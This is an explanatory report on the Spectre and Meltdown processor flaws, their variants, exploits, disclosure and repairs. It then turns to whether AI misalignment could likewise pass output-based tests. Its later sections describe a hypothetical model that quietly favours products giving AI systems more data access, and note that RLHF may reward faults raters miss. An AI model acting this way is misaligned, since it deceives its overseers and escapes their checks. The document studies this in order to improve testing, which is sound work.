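The attack leaked up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16% accuracy. At that speed, it could leak about 45 bytes in 30 seconds. The researchers targeted a login token in a program they controlled. Cloudflare, where two of them worked, found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers, and has since changed its defences.

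This attack used processor behavior already known from 2018. The researchers showed that a protection that relies on the known attack being slow stops working when somebody makes the attack faster.

### How many variants, and how often?

The variants are hard to count because researchers disagree about what a variant is. Hill and colleagues list NetSpectre separately, while Canella and colleagues regard it as variant 1 in a new setting. NetSpectre leaks less than one bit a minute, but it works over a network without running any of the attacker's code on the victim's machine. Hill and colleagues also list PortSmash, an ordinary side channel that does not depend on discarded instructions.

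Xiong and Szefer used a public database of reported flaws. For 2018, it listed 14 flaws that could expose information on Intel products, and nine of these were transient execution attacks. For 2019, it listed nine such flaws, of which four were transient execution attacks.

These numbers do not show that discoveries are slowing down, because they cover only two years and one manufacturer and end before Load Value Injection, Retbleed and the attacks on Apple's chips. Those later attacks show only that discoveries continued. The fall from nine identifiers to four is also a poor measure of importance, since the four date from 2019, the year of the buffer leaks, which undermined the belief that new hardware had solved the problem.

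### An old idea in new places

It is harder to say how long a leak had existed than when researchers found it, because its age depends on when the feature behind it entered the chips. Intel introduced both SGX and the fallback for returns with Skylake in 2015. The leak from enclaves had therefore existed for at most about three years when Foreshadow appeared, although the cache behaviour behind it may be older. The weakness that Retbleed used had existed on Intel's chips for about seven years when that attack appeared.

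Apple released the M2 in 2022 and the M3 in 2023, so these leaks were at most about three years old in 2025. Unlike the flaws of 2018, they appeared in chips released years after Spectre had become public. Randal accepts that the designers who first developed speculation could not have known about such attacks, but writes that modern designers "have no such excuse". Publishing the idea behind an attack evidently does not stop manufacturers from building new versions of the flaw.

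Most of the later attacks applied the old idea to a different predictor, exception or buffer, or trained a known predictor from a different place. Load Value Injection is the strongest candidate for a new idea, but it repeats a reversal that Horn had already made in 2017. The buffer leaks also extended the original concept somewhat, because an attacker no longer had to specify the secret's address.

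New attacks came quickly compared with the two decades before 2017. Knowing the concept was probably the main reason, since Canella and colleagues concluded in a 2020 review that discoveries increasingly build on a systematic view of the field. But the amount of work also grew. Randal refers to hundreds of papers published within six years, and that many researchers would have found more attacks than a handful of part-time enthusiasts even without a better theory. We can't tell from the history how much each factor contributed. Retbleed also shows that knowing both the concept and the weak point does not guarantee a quick discovery.

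Hill and colleagues wrote in January 2019 that the real "spectre" of Spectre was that nobody knew its limits. They meant that engineers could fix the known variants but could not tell how many remained undiscovered. Researchers were already discussing leaks through memory banks, arithmetic units and graphics processors. Hill and colleagues also worried that people would tire of the subject and respond slowly to new variants. They asked whether the discoveries would ever end, or whether society would have to manage such flaws permanently, as it manages crime.

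Later work supports their concern about Spectre more than their concern about Meltdown. By 2023, Randal had sorted the Spectre attacks into seven groups by what triggers the speculation, compared with the four predictors of 2018. The additions include the branch history buffer, string comparisons and division. Randal argues that any predictor could start an attack, and that only removing speculation altogether has so far eliminated every variant. Meltdown has been easier to fix in new chips.

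Hill and colleagues had been too optimistic in thinking that variant 2 would also be relatively straightforward to repair in new hardware. For variants 1 and 4, they hoped for new approaches. Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues still described both as a critical concern in *dfence* (August 2026) and proposed a new processor instruction to defend against them. They expect that, with very small changes, the instruction could also stop SLAP, which suggests that this attack on Apple's chips closely resembles the ones from 2018.

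## Was the flaw used for harm, and could it be repaired?

By October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack on a real victim using Spectre or Meltdown. Reports of malware appeared within weeks of the disclosure, and a professional exploit turned up in 2021, but neither led to a known theft.

### The samples of 2018 and 2021

The German testing institute AV-TEST began collecting programs related to the flaws in January 2018. It had 77 on 17 January, 119 by 23 January and 139 by the end of the month, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. SC Magazine's *Over 100 in-the-wild malware samples found searching for machines prone to Spectre* treated them as the work of cybercriminals, but also reported that the security company Fortinet had analysed most of the first 119 and found only variations on the demonstration code that researchers had published.

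Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, looked up some of the files and found names such as "MeltdownTest.exe". Criminals usually compress or scramble their malware to hide it from scanners, but these files were neither compressed nor scrambled. AV-TEST's *Security Report 2018 2019* later described most of them as test samples that manufacturers and security firms had used to check their own products.

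The program that surfaced in 2021 was more serious. In *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021), Julien Voisin analysed a working Linux exploit that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. The exploit used variant 1 to read files that ordinary users aren't allowed to open, by default the one holding the system's scrambled passwords. It started a login attempt in the background so that Linux would load this file into memory, then located it there and copied it out. On a vulnerable machine in Voisin's lab, this took a couple of minutes.

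According to SecurityWeek's *Should You Be Concerned About the Recently Leaked Spectre Exploits?*, the exploit came from CANVAS, a commercial toolkit for testing computer defences. Its maker, Immunity, had written the exploit in 2018, and a leaked copy of the toolkit had begun to circulate on hacker forums. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* reported no evidence that the exploit had been used in an attack and suggested that a tester might have uploaded it. By 2021 it was also out of date, because it needed an old version of the Linux kernel and failed on processors with an active feature called SMAP, which restricts the kernel's access to user programs' memory.

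Since then, the publicly known attacks on commercial services have been demonstrations by researchers, such as the one on Cloudflare in 2026. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reports that Cloudflare found no signs of real exploitation over the previous three years.

### What the lack of known attacks is worth

These attacks copy data without altering it, so the victim won't notice anything missing. If the attacker later logs in with a stolen password, the login looks genuine, and an investigator has little reason to suspect the processor.

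Security software did poorly even against a finished exploit. None of VirusTotal's scanners flagged the CANVAS file until Voisin wrote about it, roughly three years after Immunity built it. Soon afterwards, 27 of 63 scanners flagged it. Cloudflare's statement has a similar weakness, because the company's monitor had missed the researchers' own attack.

Still, the lack of cases is fairly good evidence that ordinary criminals made little use of the flaws. Malware that criminals spread to thousands of machines tends to end up in sample collections, and AV-TEST was looking for it from the first weeks. Grooten had expected to see little of it. He argued that attacks that only read memory appeal to few criminals because they don't let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine or open stored files. He compared them to Heartbleed, an unrelated flaw that also exposed large chunks of memory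 and that he thought few, if any, attackers had exploited.

We can infer very little from the same lack of cases about whether an intelligence agency used the flaw against a few chosen targets. We can infer almost nothing about the years before 2018, because defenders did not know there was anything to watch for. Schneier told Communications of the ACM that "we have no idea" whether the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) or any other country had used the flaw.

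### Seven months of secrecy

Project Zero normally gives manufacturers 90 days to release a repair. Horn reported the flaw on 1 June 2017, so that period would have ended on 30 August. SecurityWeek, summarising letters the companies later sent to Congress, reported that Project Zero consulted them before setting the embargo and extended it because the flaw and its repairs were so complex.

During the embargo, the chip makers and the large software and cloud companies that had to prepare repairs knew about the flaws, but governments mostly did not. Global News reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, let the chip makers decide whether to tell governments. Intel informed US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, only on 3 January, after press reports had begun to circulate. techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*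 reports that Intel's reason was that hackers had not exploited the flaws. Intel could not have known that, because an attack leaves so few traces.

Senator John Thune said at a hearing in July 2018 that IBM was the only company that reported contacting the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk. No company had asked for help from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates disclosures among manufacturers.

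Several Chinese companies knew about the flaws during the embargo. i360Gov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs* summarises testimony that chip makers had notified numerous Chinese firms, which probably told their government. The witnesses were inferring that the government was told. If they were right, a foreign government could have exploited the flaws while the embargo kept many of the people who had to defend against them from knowing about them.

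The secret was hard to keep because Linux developers work in public, and KAISER had already drawn questions by November. The technology news site The Register published a story on 2 January, a week before the planned announcement. According to CyberScoop, a tweet also drew wider scrutiny and forced the companies to publish quickly.

Companies inside the embargo had a long head start. By 9 January, Microsoft had patches for 41 of the 45 versions of Windows it supported. Members of Congress worried that everyone else had been "caught off-guard", Fox News reported. Even with seven months to prepare, Intel halted its first firmware patches later in January after they caused spontaneous reboots, according to The Hacker News (2018).

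### A full repair for Meltdown

KAISER's two address maps, which engineers came to call page-table isolation, were the main software repair for Meltdown. Some processors could label stored address translations by program, which made switching between the maps faster. IBM chose a different repair for its Power processors. Hill and colleagues explain that the operating system empties the nearest cache before it returns control to a user program, so Meltdown cannot be used to read secrets from that cache.

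Manufacturers could remove the cause of Meltdown in new chips by changing how the processor handles permission checks. Intel announced in 2018 that its Cascade Lake server processors would signal to the operating system that they did not have the flaw and needed no software repair. This hardware change completely fixes the original Meltdown without requiring programmers to find or change vulnerable code, but the related leaks from buffers needed their own repairs.

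### Retpolines and predictor controls

For Spectre variant 2, Intel and AMD added controls meant to stop an attacker from choosing where the processor runs ahead. They did this through microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor that a manufacturer can update after sale. One control clears the branch predictor's records when the processor switches between programs. Another restricts predictions when a program calls the kernel, and a third stops one thread on a core from influencing predictions for the other. Setting a control can be slow because the processor must finish pending work first.

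Google's retpoline avoids the vulnerable predictor altogether. Suppose the contacts app has to jump to the code for sending a text. With a retpoline, the jump works as follows:

1. The app makes a function call. The processor records the return address in memory and also in its own short list of expected returns.
2. The app overwrites the copy in memory with the address of the texting code.
3. The app executes a return instruction. The processor predicts the destination from its own list and runs ahead into a small loop that does nothing.
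4. The processor reads the real address from memory, abandons the loop and continues with the texting code.

The processor therefore predicts wrongly every time, but the instructions it runs as a result are harmless. Each wrong prediction slows the program. Retpolines protect only programs rebuilt to use them, and Intel noted that its processors from the Broadwell generation on also needed a microcode update for full protection.

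### Variant 1, one check at a time

Variant 1 is harder to repair because the barrier it bypasses exists only in software. A protection bit marks kernel memory for the processor, but nothing marks `n < count` in the address book as protecting a secret, so the processor can't distinguish it from thousands of similar comparisons that protect nothing. Hill and colleagues give this as a main reason hardware repairs are difficult.

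Programmers therefore have to protect the dangerous checks themselves. Intel recommended placing a fence after each one, an instruction that makes the processor wait until the check is complete. Clamping the index is usually cheaper:

```
if n < count:
    n      = clamp(n, count)
    letter = initials[n]
```

Here `clamp` uses arithmetic to leave a valid n unchanged and turn an invalid one into 0. If an attacker asks for entry 5,000 in a book of 200, the processor may still guess that the check will succeed. But it can't compute the index until `count` arrives, and then it reads entry 0 instead of the secret. Unrelated instructions can continue while the processor waits for `count`.

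A compiler can add similar protection automatically. With speculative load hardening, the program tracks whether the processor has guessed wrongly and, if it has, blanks out values before they can leak.

Manual repair is unreliable because programmers can miss dangerous checks. Intel analyzed the Linux kernel in 2018 and found only a handful of places that needed a fence, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* warns that its list of attack scenarios may be incomplete. Kocher told *Communications of the ACM* that such repairs are "very hard to test", because a program works just as well when a repair is missing, so the tests that missed Spectre cannot show whether a programmer has fixed it.

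The problem was worst for browser makers, because browsers constantly run scripts written by strangers. They first made the clocks available to scripts less precise. Schwarzl and colleagues write that they then gave up on stopping Spectre within a process and turned to process isolation. Site isolation doesn't remove the leak, but it runs each website in a separate process, so a script that reads all the memory of its own process finds little that belongs to other sites.

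After the 2026 attack, Cloudflare adopted a related approach, using protection keys to lock each customer's part of memory within the shared process. This works only if the processor enforces the keys during speculation, which at least one Intel server chip failed to do in 2018.

### What the repairs cost

The slowdown depends heavily on what a program does. Page-table isolation has the largest effect on programs that call the kernel often, because every call switches maps. For variant 1, the slowdown depends mostly on the number of protected checks.

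| Repair | Workload | Added running time | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-table isolation, KAISER prototype | The Graz group's original measurements | 0.28% | 2017 |
| Page-table isolation, later version | Certain operations in one Amazon test | about 400% | 2018, for a test in 2017 |
| Fences throughout (variant 1) | SPEC2017, a standard set of test programs | about 300% | cited in August 2026 |
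| Speculative load hardening on all branches (variant 1) | SPEC2017 | about 150% | cited in August 2026 |
| Speculative load hardening (variant 1) | Cryptographic programs on a prototype chip | up to 9% | August 2026 |
| Disabling the prediction behind variant 4 | Cryptographic programs on a prototype chip | up to 56% | August 2026 |

The last four rows come from Davoli and colleagues, who took the SPEC2017 figures from earlier work. An added 300% means a program takes four times as long, so few users would accept fences everywhere. The new instruction Davoli and colleagues propose added less than 1% on average in their cryptographic tests, but it exists only in their prototype.

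The repairs are piecemeal largely because removing speculation would make processors much slower. Hill and colleagues doubted that anyone could sell a fast processor without it, and manufacturers could not rewire the chips already in use. But they could update microcode, and software companies could change address maps and compilers. Each repair therefore blocks a particular route to the secret and leaves as much speculation running as possible.

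### The position in 2025 and 2026

This approach can fail when an attacker combines two flaws that are each blocked on their own. In a project called Rain, the Dutch research group VUSec rented machines on Google Cloud and used two flaws from 2018 together, Spectre and the version of Foreshadow that affects virtual machines. Developers had repaired the code patterns that Spectre needs but left many partial patterns alone because they seemed harmless. Foreshadow's cause was still present in the older processors, where software only blocked its known uses. The researchers needed only a partial pattern to show that a customer could find and read a web server's secret key within hours.

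New Variant 2 attacks have also kept appearing. In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT timed a hardware interrupt to arrive after the processor had cleared its branch predictor and before the kernel used it. On an AMD machine with Linux's default defences on, they read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second and obtained the password file in five of ten attempts. Linux now has a fix.

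On 29 September 2026, VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, another attack on variant 2 (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). It affects systems that generate machine code while a program runs, as browsers do. The predictor can retain a destination after the system has replaced the code there. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that Linux began clearing the predictor in such cases in July, before the disclosure, while Mozilla prioritised site isolation in Firefox.

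Chips from other manufacturers do not necessarily include the repairs. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) examined commercial out-of-order processors built on RISC-V, a newer architecture, and found them vulnerable to several Spectre attacks. Many people had assumed that these chips were too simple to be affected, and Linux lacked defences for them.

### Why so little harm is known

The first piece of luck was that the people known to have found the flaws reported them, giving manufacturers months to prepare. Finders like those behind the private collection RAND studied might not have done so.

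The attacks were also hard to use, partly because an attacker usually has to get code running on the victim's machine first. But Lipp told SecurityWeek that capable attackers could have built an exploit like Immunity's fairly easily from the published demonstrations, so technical difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. Voisin pointed out that there were better ways to take control of a Linux machine, such as a recent bug in the `sudo` command. Few criminals need a processor flaw while ordinary software offers such openings, but that would change if software became much more secure.

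Finally, software could block much of the danger on chips people already owned. This was also partly luck, because KAISER already existed for another purpose, so companies could spend the embargo adapting it instead of inventing a defence. Variant 1 had no comparable general repair, so users have had to rely more on the difficulty of exploiting it.

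## Could AI misalignment be hidden in the same way?

Spectre and Meltdown lasted because engineers tested the results of instructions, and the leak was elsewhere. An argument of the same shape applies to AI models:

1. Developers accept a model largely because its outputs pass tests.
2. The people who write the tests start from a list of things that could go wrong, such as helping to build a weapon or lying to a user.
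3. A model could have a harmful disposition that is on nobody's list and doesn't change its outputs in any way the testers score.
4. Such a model would pass as often as a model without the disposition, so a pass is no evidence that the disposition is absent.

Misalignment could stay hidden even if the model isn't deceptive and the developer is careful. Suppose a company uses a model to recommend software, and whenever two products are equally good, the model picks the one that gives AI systems more access to the company's data. Testers grade thousands of recommendations and find nothing wrong, because either product was a reasonable choice. Anyone who thought to collect the ties from those same results and count which products the model picked could find the bias in an afternoon.

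This conclusion gives no reason to think that any particular model has such a disposition. A separate possible reason is that people understand very little about what models learn from training. Dung and Mai (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers cannot yet explain well why a model extends its training to new situations in one way rather than another, even when that training is meant to make it behave well.

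### Which steps match the processors

| Step | Processors | AI models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept the product on its results | Engineers compared official results with a reference model | Testers judge samples of output, usually without a complete standard of the right answer | Fairly close |
| The tests reflect an idea of what can go wrong | The architecture left out timing | The list leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of | Close |
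| A flaw exists outside that idea | Researchers have measured it | This is a supposition | Loose |
| A pass is no evidence about the flaw | Intel's and AMD's chips both passed, and only Intel's had Meltdown | This follows if such a flaw exists | Close |
| Once someone has the idea, a simple test gives a true answer | An attacker times a memory read | Nobody knows what the measurement would be | Loose |

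The argument depends mostly on the second row. In both cases, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the idea behind the tests is incomplete. AI developers have one advantage. They never had a single definition of a correct model to defend, so they can add a new kind of test whenever somebody proposes one. Some also look inside their models instead of relying on outputs alone, so the first step applies only partly to them.

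The comparison is weakest in the third row. A vulnerable chip leaked data to anyone who ran the right few instructions, but a model's disposition might show up only in rare situations, or only when the model isn't being graded.

The processor flaw also may not have been missed only because nobody thought of it. *Failure of Imagination* (2018), a blog post from the June after the disclosure, doubts that explanation. Its author had thought of processor caches on first hearing of side-channel attacks, but assumed that Intel's engineers had already dealt with the problem. If others did the same, a flaw could have gone unchecked because everyone believed someone else was responsible for it. Schneier's explanation, that the people with the right expertise were busy elsewhere, also suggests that more than a missing idea was to blame. AI developers could fix either of these failures by assigning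 the work to someone, but they can't assign anyone to test for something that nobody has thought of.

### Questioning assumptions instead of blocking attacks

The writers who come closest to this argument did not take it from Spectre or Meltdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* in November 2017, several weeks before the two flaws were disclosed. In it, a security professional explains to a philanthropist why secure software is so hard to write, and Yudkowsky steps in to apply the lesson to AI.

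Yudkowsky calls it ordinary paranoia when a programmer imagines attacks and blocks them. For example, someone worried about thieves reading a file of passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Yudkowsky thinks defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions is a deeper skill. A programmer with that skill would be uneasy assuming that nobody can read the file, and would store the passwords only in a scrambled form that the computer itself can't reverse, so that a thief who reads the file gains much less.

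He also shows why random testing is no substitute for this. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10<sup>2,400</sup> possible inputs. If 10<sup>100</sup> of them make it misbehave, a tester who tries a billion random inputs a second will never find one, but an attacker who understands the program might. Meltdown's leak, by contrast, wasn't rare. Random test programs may have triggered it many times without the engineers noticing, because they were comparing registers.

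KAISER is a good example of the deeper kind of defence because it stopped an attack its designers hadn't thought possible. Yudkowsky also advises programmers to treat even a harmless surprise as proof that they have misunderstood the system. The Xbox crashes Bruce Dawson encountered were such a surprise, though he reasonably treated them as a reliability problem.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that might improve itself overnight. Its designers should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person, so that safety doesn't depend on guessing how fast it could improve. But designers can remove an assumption only after noticing it, and chip designers had not noticed that they were assuming discarded work was harmless. One commenter, who had recently taken a course in computer security, doubted that the two skills are distinct and thought most bad software came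 from organisations without even ordinary paranoia. If AI development is like that, checking properly for known problems may be more useful at present than searching for unknown ones.

*On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives speculative execution as an example of a processor reading other parts of memory and quickly erasing what it read, but doesn't name Spectre. The essay is about the mental habits of hackers, not misalignment. Gwern describes these habits as ignoring what a system is supposed to be made of and working with what it is really made of. In one example, a burglar who wanted to get into a closely guarded hotel office broke into the suite next door and cut through the back of a closet with a drywall knife.

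Gwern argues that such openings must exist unless engineers carefully remove them, because the properties people rely on don't exist at the lower level. Memory is "forbidden" only while every part of the chip enforces the restriction, and Intel's chips failed to do so for a few nanoseconds. The same reasoning applies to a word like "honest". Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a model's answers look honest to whoever is grading them, and more than one set of numbers might produce such answers. This is a reason to suspect that the model's mechanism doesn't fully match the description "honest", but it doesn't show where the mismatch is or whether it does any harm.

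### Problems that decision-makers can't see

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) describes a different way that safety problems can be missed. It calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a model while a legible problem is clearly unsolved, but they may well release one that has an illegible problem.

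Wei Dai concludes from this that solving a legible problem can do harm, because it removes a reason to delay release and leaves less time for the illegible problems, which nobody in charge can see. Dai therefore considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it.

Neither the post nor the discussion below it mentions Spectre or Meltdown, and the distinction applies only partly here. It concerns who can see a problem, and Wei Dai has in mind problems that at least one person already sees. Meltdown was such a problem for about a year after Fogh first suspected it. Before 2016, as far as anyone knows, it was illegible to everybody. Wei Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists mostly philosophical or strategic problems, such as the risk that power gained through AI will corrupt the people who hold it, and these differ in kind from a hidden disposition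 in a tested model.

One commenter sorted illegible problems into four kinds: those that will affect only future systems, those that take a long chain of reasoning to understand, those that are politically or emotionally inconvenient, and those that come from a wrong assumption about existing systems. The processor flaw fits the last kind almost exactly.

JohnW, another participant in the thread, thought work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF might do this by removing the faults raters notice and leaving, or even rewarding, the ones they don't.

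Several people doubted that leaders would stop for a problem they could see. One of them noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai replied that the argument still holds for whichever problems really would delay a release. The sceptic who raised the Grok example also worried that the legible problems might be the important ones, in which case the advice would send scarce researchers to study unimportant problems. The same worry reasonably applies to the hidden-flaw argument, since a list of failures that many people have worked on probably contains a good share of the serious ones.

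In the same thread, Wei Dai was surprised that nobody seemed to have written down such a simple idea in two or three decades. Someone replied that there are far more possible lines of thought than specialists to follow them, so finding an easy idea can be harder than working out a difficult one. Another commenter then pointed to a 2023 talk that he thought already contained the core of the idea.

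*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* advises decision-makers to assume that there are important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, and not to judge a release only by the state of the problems they know about. Of the ideas discussed here, this advice comes closest to the case of Spectre and Meltdown.

### What a passed test is worth

How much this should lower anyone's confidence depends on how much the tests miss. As an invented example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned. The tests never raise a false alarm. They cover only certain kinds of misalignment, but they catch 90% of the models with those kinds. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be misaligned.

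If the tests cover 80% of the kinds of misalignment, weighted by how likely each kind is, then 160 of the 200 misaligned models are of a kind the tests could catch. The tests catch 144 of them. The other 56 misaligned models pass, along with the 800 sound ones. Passing therefore usefully lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 20% to 56 in 856, or about 6.5%.

If the tests cover only half of the kinds of misalignment, they catch 90 misaligned models and miss 110. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned is then 110 in 910, or about 12%.

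A developer might respond by improving the tests. Suppose the tests then catch every model with a kind of misalignment they cover. The 100 models with other kinds still pass, so the chance that a passing model is misaligned falls only to 100 in 900, or about 11%.

| Share of kinds covered | Chance of misalignment after a pass, if tests catch 90% | The same, if tests catch 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
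| 60% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| None | 20% | 20% |

Better tests for known kinds of misalignment stop helping because they can only catch more models in the group they already cover. At 50% coverage, that group contributes just 10 of the 110 misaligned models that pass. Extending the existing tests to another tenth of the kinds would catch more misaligned models than perfecting them. If *p* is the chance that a model is misaligned before testing, *s* the share of kinds covered and *c* the catch rate, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is *p*(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *pcs*). Even when *c* is 1, that chance is still *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

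The usual comparison tests for processors could detect almost no timing leaks, so twenty years of passing them barely changed the chance that such a leak existed.

The result depends just as much on the starting estimate of 20%. Somebody who starts at 1% ends at about 0.6% with half the kinds of failure covered, and may reasonably feel safe. The argument limits how much reassurance a pass can give, but it doesn't give someone with a low starting estimate a reason for alarm. Dividing failures into covered and uncovered kinds is also a simplification, because a test for one failure sometimes exposes another by accident.

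Coverage is the most important number, but running the tests doesn't measure it. A tester could plant flaws in models and count how many the tests find, but only for kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of. A developer who considers coverage of 80% and 50% equally likely should put the chance of a hidden flaw after a pass at about 9.4%.

*Security Mindset* (2022), an essay by a security professional with more than twenty years in the field, describes testing one organisation's website every year and reporting the same flaw every time. The staff had worked only on the failures they knew, writing ever more complicated filters to block the previous year's attack instead of correcting the cause. The essay argues that AI safety will need people "who can dream up entirely new classes of failures", because nobody can write a test suite for a problem that nobody has thought of. It also recommends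 keeping long lists of known failures, because after enough examples someone may see what they have in common. In this way, ordinary testing can lead to the idea for a new class of failure.

### Safeguards that fail together

Adding more safeguards helps less if they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai start from James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which imperfect safeguards are layered so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a developer uses ten safety methods, each with a 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single method.

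Even a small overlap makes the calculated risk far too low. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten methods at once, the total risk is at least 1%, which is 100 million times the figure for independent methods. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a password file hidden behind seven keys, where a thief who has found two of the keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

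Dung and Mai checked seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might make them fail. All the methods except a proposal for an AI that explains the world without acting in it could fail if models generalize their safety training to new situations in dangerous ways. The three methods that are cheapest to add to current models (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one) could all fail under the same five conditions. Two of the more ambitious methods were vulnerable to the fewest conditions, but they would cost developers more or reduce performance.

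These judgements are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Some are unsettled even within the paper. In its table, iterated amplification is marked as free of the risk from deceptive models, but Dung and Mai write in the text that the method may be prone to it. The paper doesn't cover safety testing, Spectre or Meltdown, but its reasoning extends naturally to safety tests. Ten teams who write tests from the same list of harms have more chances to catch those harms than one team would, but they will all miss any harm that isn't listed. The table is limited in the same way, since its seven columns cover only weaknesses that somebody has already described.

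### A version that evidence can count against

Anyone who believes in hidden misalignment can respond to every test that finds nothing by saying that nobody has thought of the right test yet, and can treat every flaw that does turn up as confirmation. In that form, the claim can't be proved wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company and have a stake in the answer, but their standard is sensible. A theory about superintelligent systems can't be tested on them yet, so it should at least make testable predictions about existing ones.

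Before 2016, the claim that "processors have a serious flaw that nobody has thought of" was true, but it would have failed this standard. Someone could have made the same claim about bridges, pacemakers or any other complicated product, and there would have been no way to tell which of these claims were true. People now cite Spectre because the flaw turned out to be there. A single case chosen for that reason shows that hidden flaws are possible, but it is very weak evidence of how common they are.

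The claim can be tested if it is about coverage, for example that existing tests miss half of the ways a model could be seriously misaligned. If that is right, new kinds of test should keep finding serious problems in models that passed all the old ones. Suppose a new method covers half of the kinds of misalignment that earlier tests missed, and catches 90% of the cases of those kinds. With the numbers above, it should expose about 5% of accepted models if the old tests covered half of the kinds, but only about 2% if they covered 80%.

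A clean result on one model would hardly distinguish the two cases. Clean results on 100 unrelated models would, because the chance of getting them is about 0.6% in the first case and 12% in the second. Developers train real models in similar ways, so the models are not unrelated and the evidence would build up more slowly. The people making the claim would also have to say beforehand what counts as a new kind of test and what counts as a serious problem. Otherwise they could dismiss any clean result by saying the method wasn't new enough.

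Yudkowsky suggests an exercise that works on a smaller scale, in which a programmer who believes that nobody can guess a password replaces that belief with specific factual statements. The programmer might write that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (as hard to guess as 50 coin tosses) and that no attacker can make more than a trillion attempts. If both are true, an attacker's chance of guessing a given password is below one in a thousand, and someone can check each statement. The developer of the software adviser could likewise write down the assumption that a model that recommends sound products also chooses fairly between equally good ones. Writing it down makes it clear that nobody has tested it, and a tester could start counting which products the model picks when several are equally good.

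## Have unseen properties of AI models come to light through new ideas?

Researchers have discovered several properties of AI models that the usual tests did not show. Four questions help to decide how closely each discovery resembles that of Spectre and Meltdown:

1. Was the property there before anyone found it?
2. Had anyone looked for it?
3. Did an idea, a tool or an accident reveal it?
4. Would ordinary tests have shown it?

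The processor flaws had been in chips for years, and hardly anyone had looked for them. Researchers found them through a new idea. Comparing chips with a reference model could never have revealed them.

### Pictures that fool a network

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose answers depend on many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. In 2013 researchers judged image-recognition networks mainly by how many new pictures they labelled correctly, and by that measure the networks were good. One small network in Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) mislabelled only 1.64% of the handwritten digits in its test.

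Szegedy and colleagues questioned an assumption behind such tests, that a change too small to see would not change the network's answer. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the picture to cause an error, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. For a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, they searched for the smallest change *r* that made the network label *x* + *r* as *l*, while keeping every pixel within its normal range.

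"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that, for every picture tried on every network studied, a change that a person could hardly see made the network mislabel the picture. The paper called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Such changes made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a set of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches.

More of the usual testing would not have found this. On images of digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, carefully chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still identified 51% of them correctly.

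A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.1 and adds the results, and someone changes every pixel by 0.05. If all the changes push the total in the same direction, it moves by 3.92. If their directions are random, most cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.14. A tester who adds random noise will almost never produce the larger shift, but an attacker who knows the weights can calculate the changes that cause it.

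Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made for one network could fool others, so the weakness wasn't a quirk of one training run. The success rate varied from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) disputes the usual view that research on altering inputs to defeat learned classifiers began in 2014. Researchers had shown in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a spam filter without making it hard to read. Those filters were simple linear ones, but the idea was already complete. Biggio and Roli believe that researchers who studied deep networks rediscovered much of what earlier researchers knew.

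This claim to priority is stronger than the one people made for the 1995 paper on Intel's processors, because that paper lacked the central step of Meltdown. The new finding in 2013 was that accurate image networks had the same weakness, and that changes too small to see could exploit it.

Researchers know about the weakness but have not removed it. Adding adversarial examples to the training pictures helps, and Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this. But *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still reports the problem in a standard type of image network.

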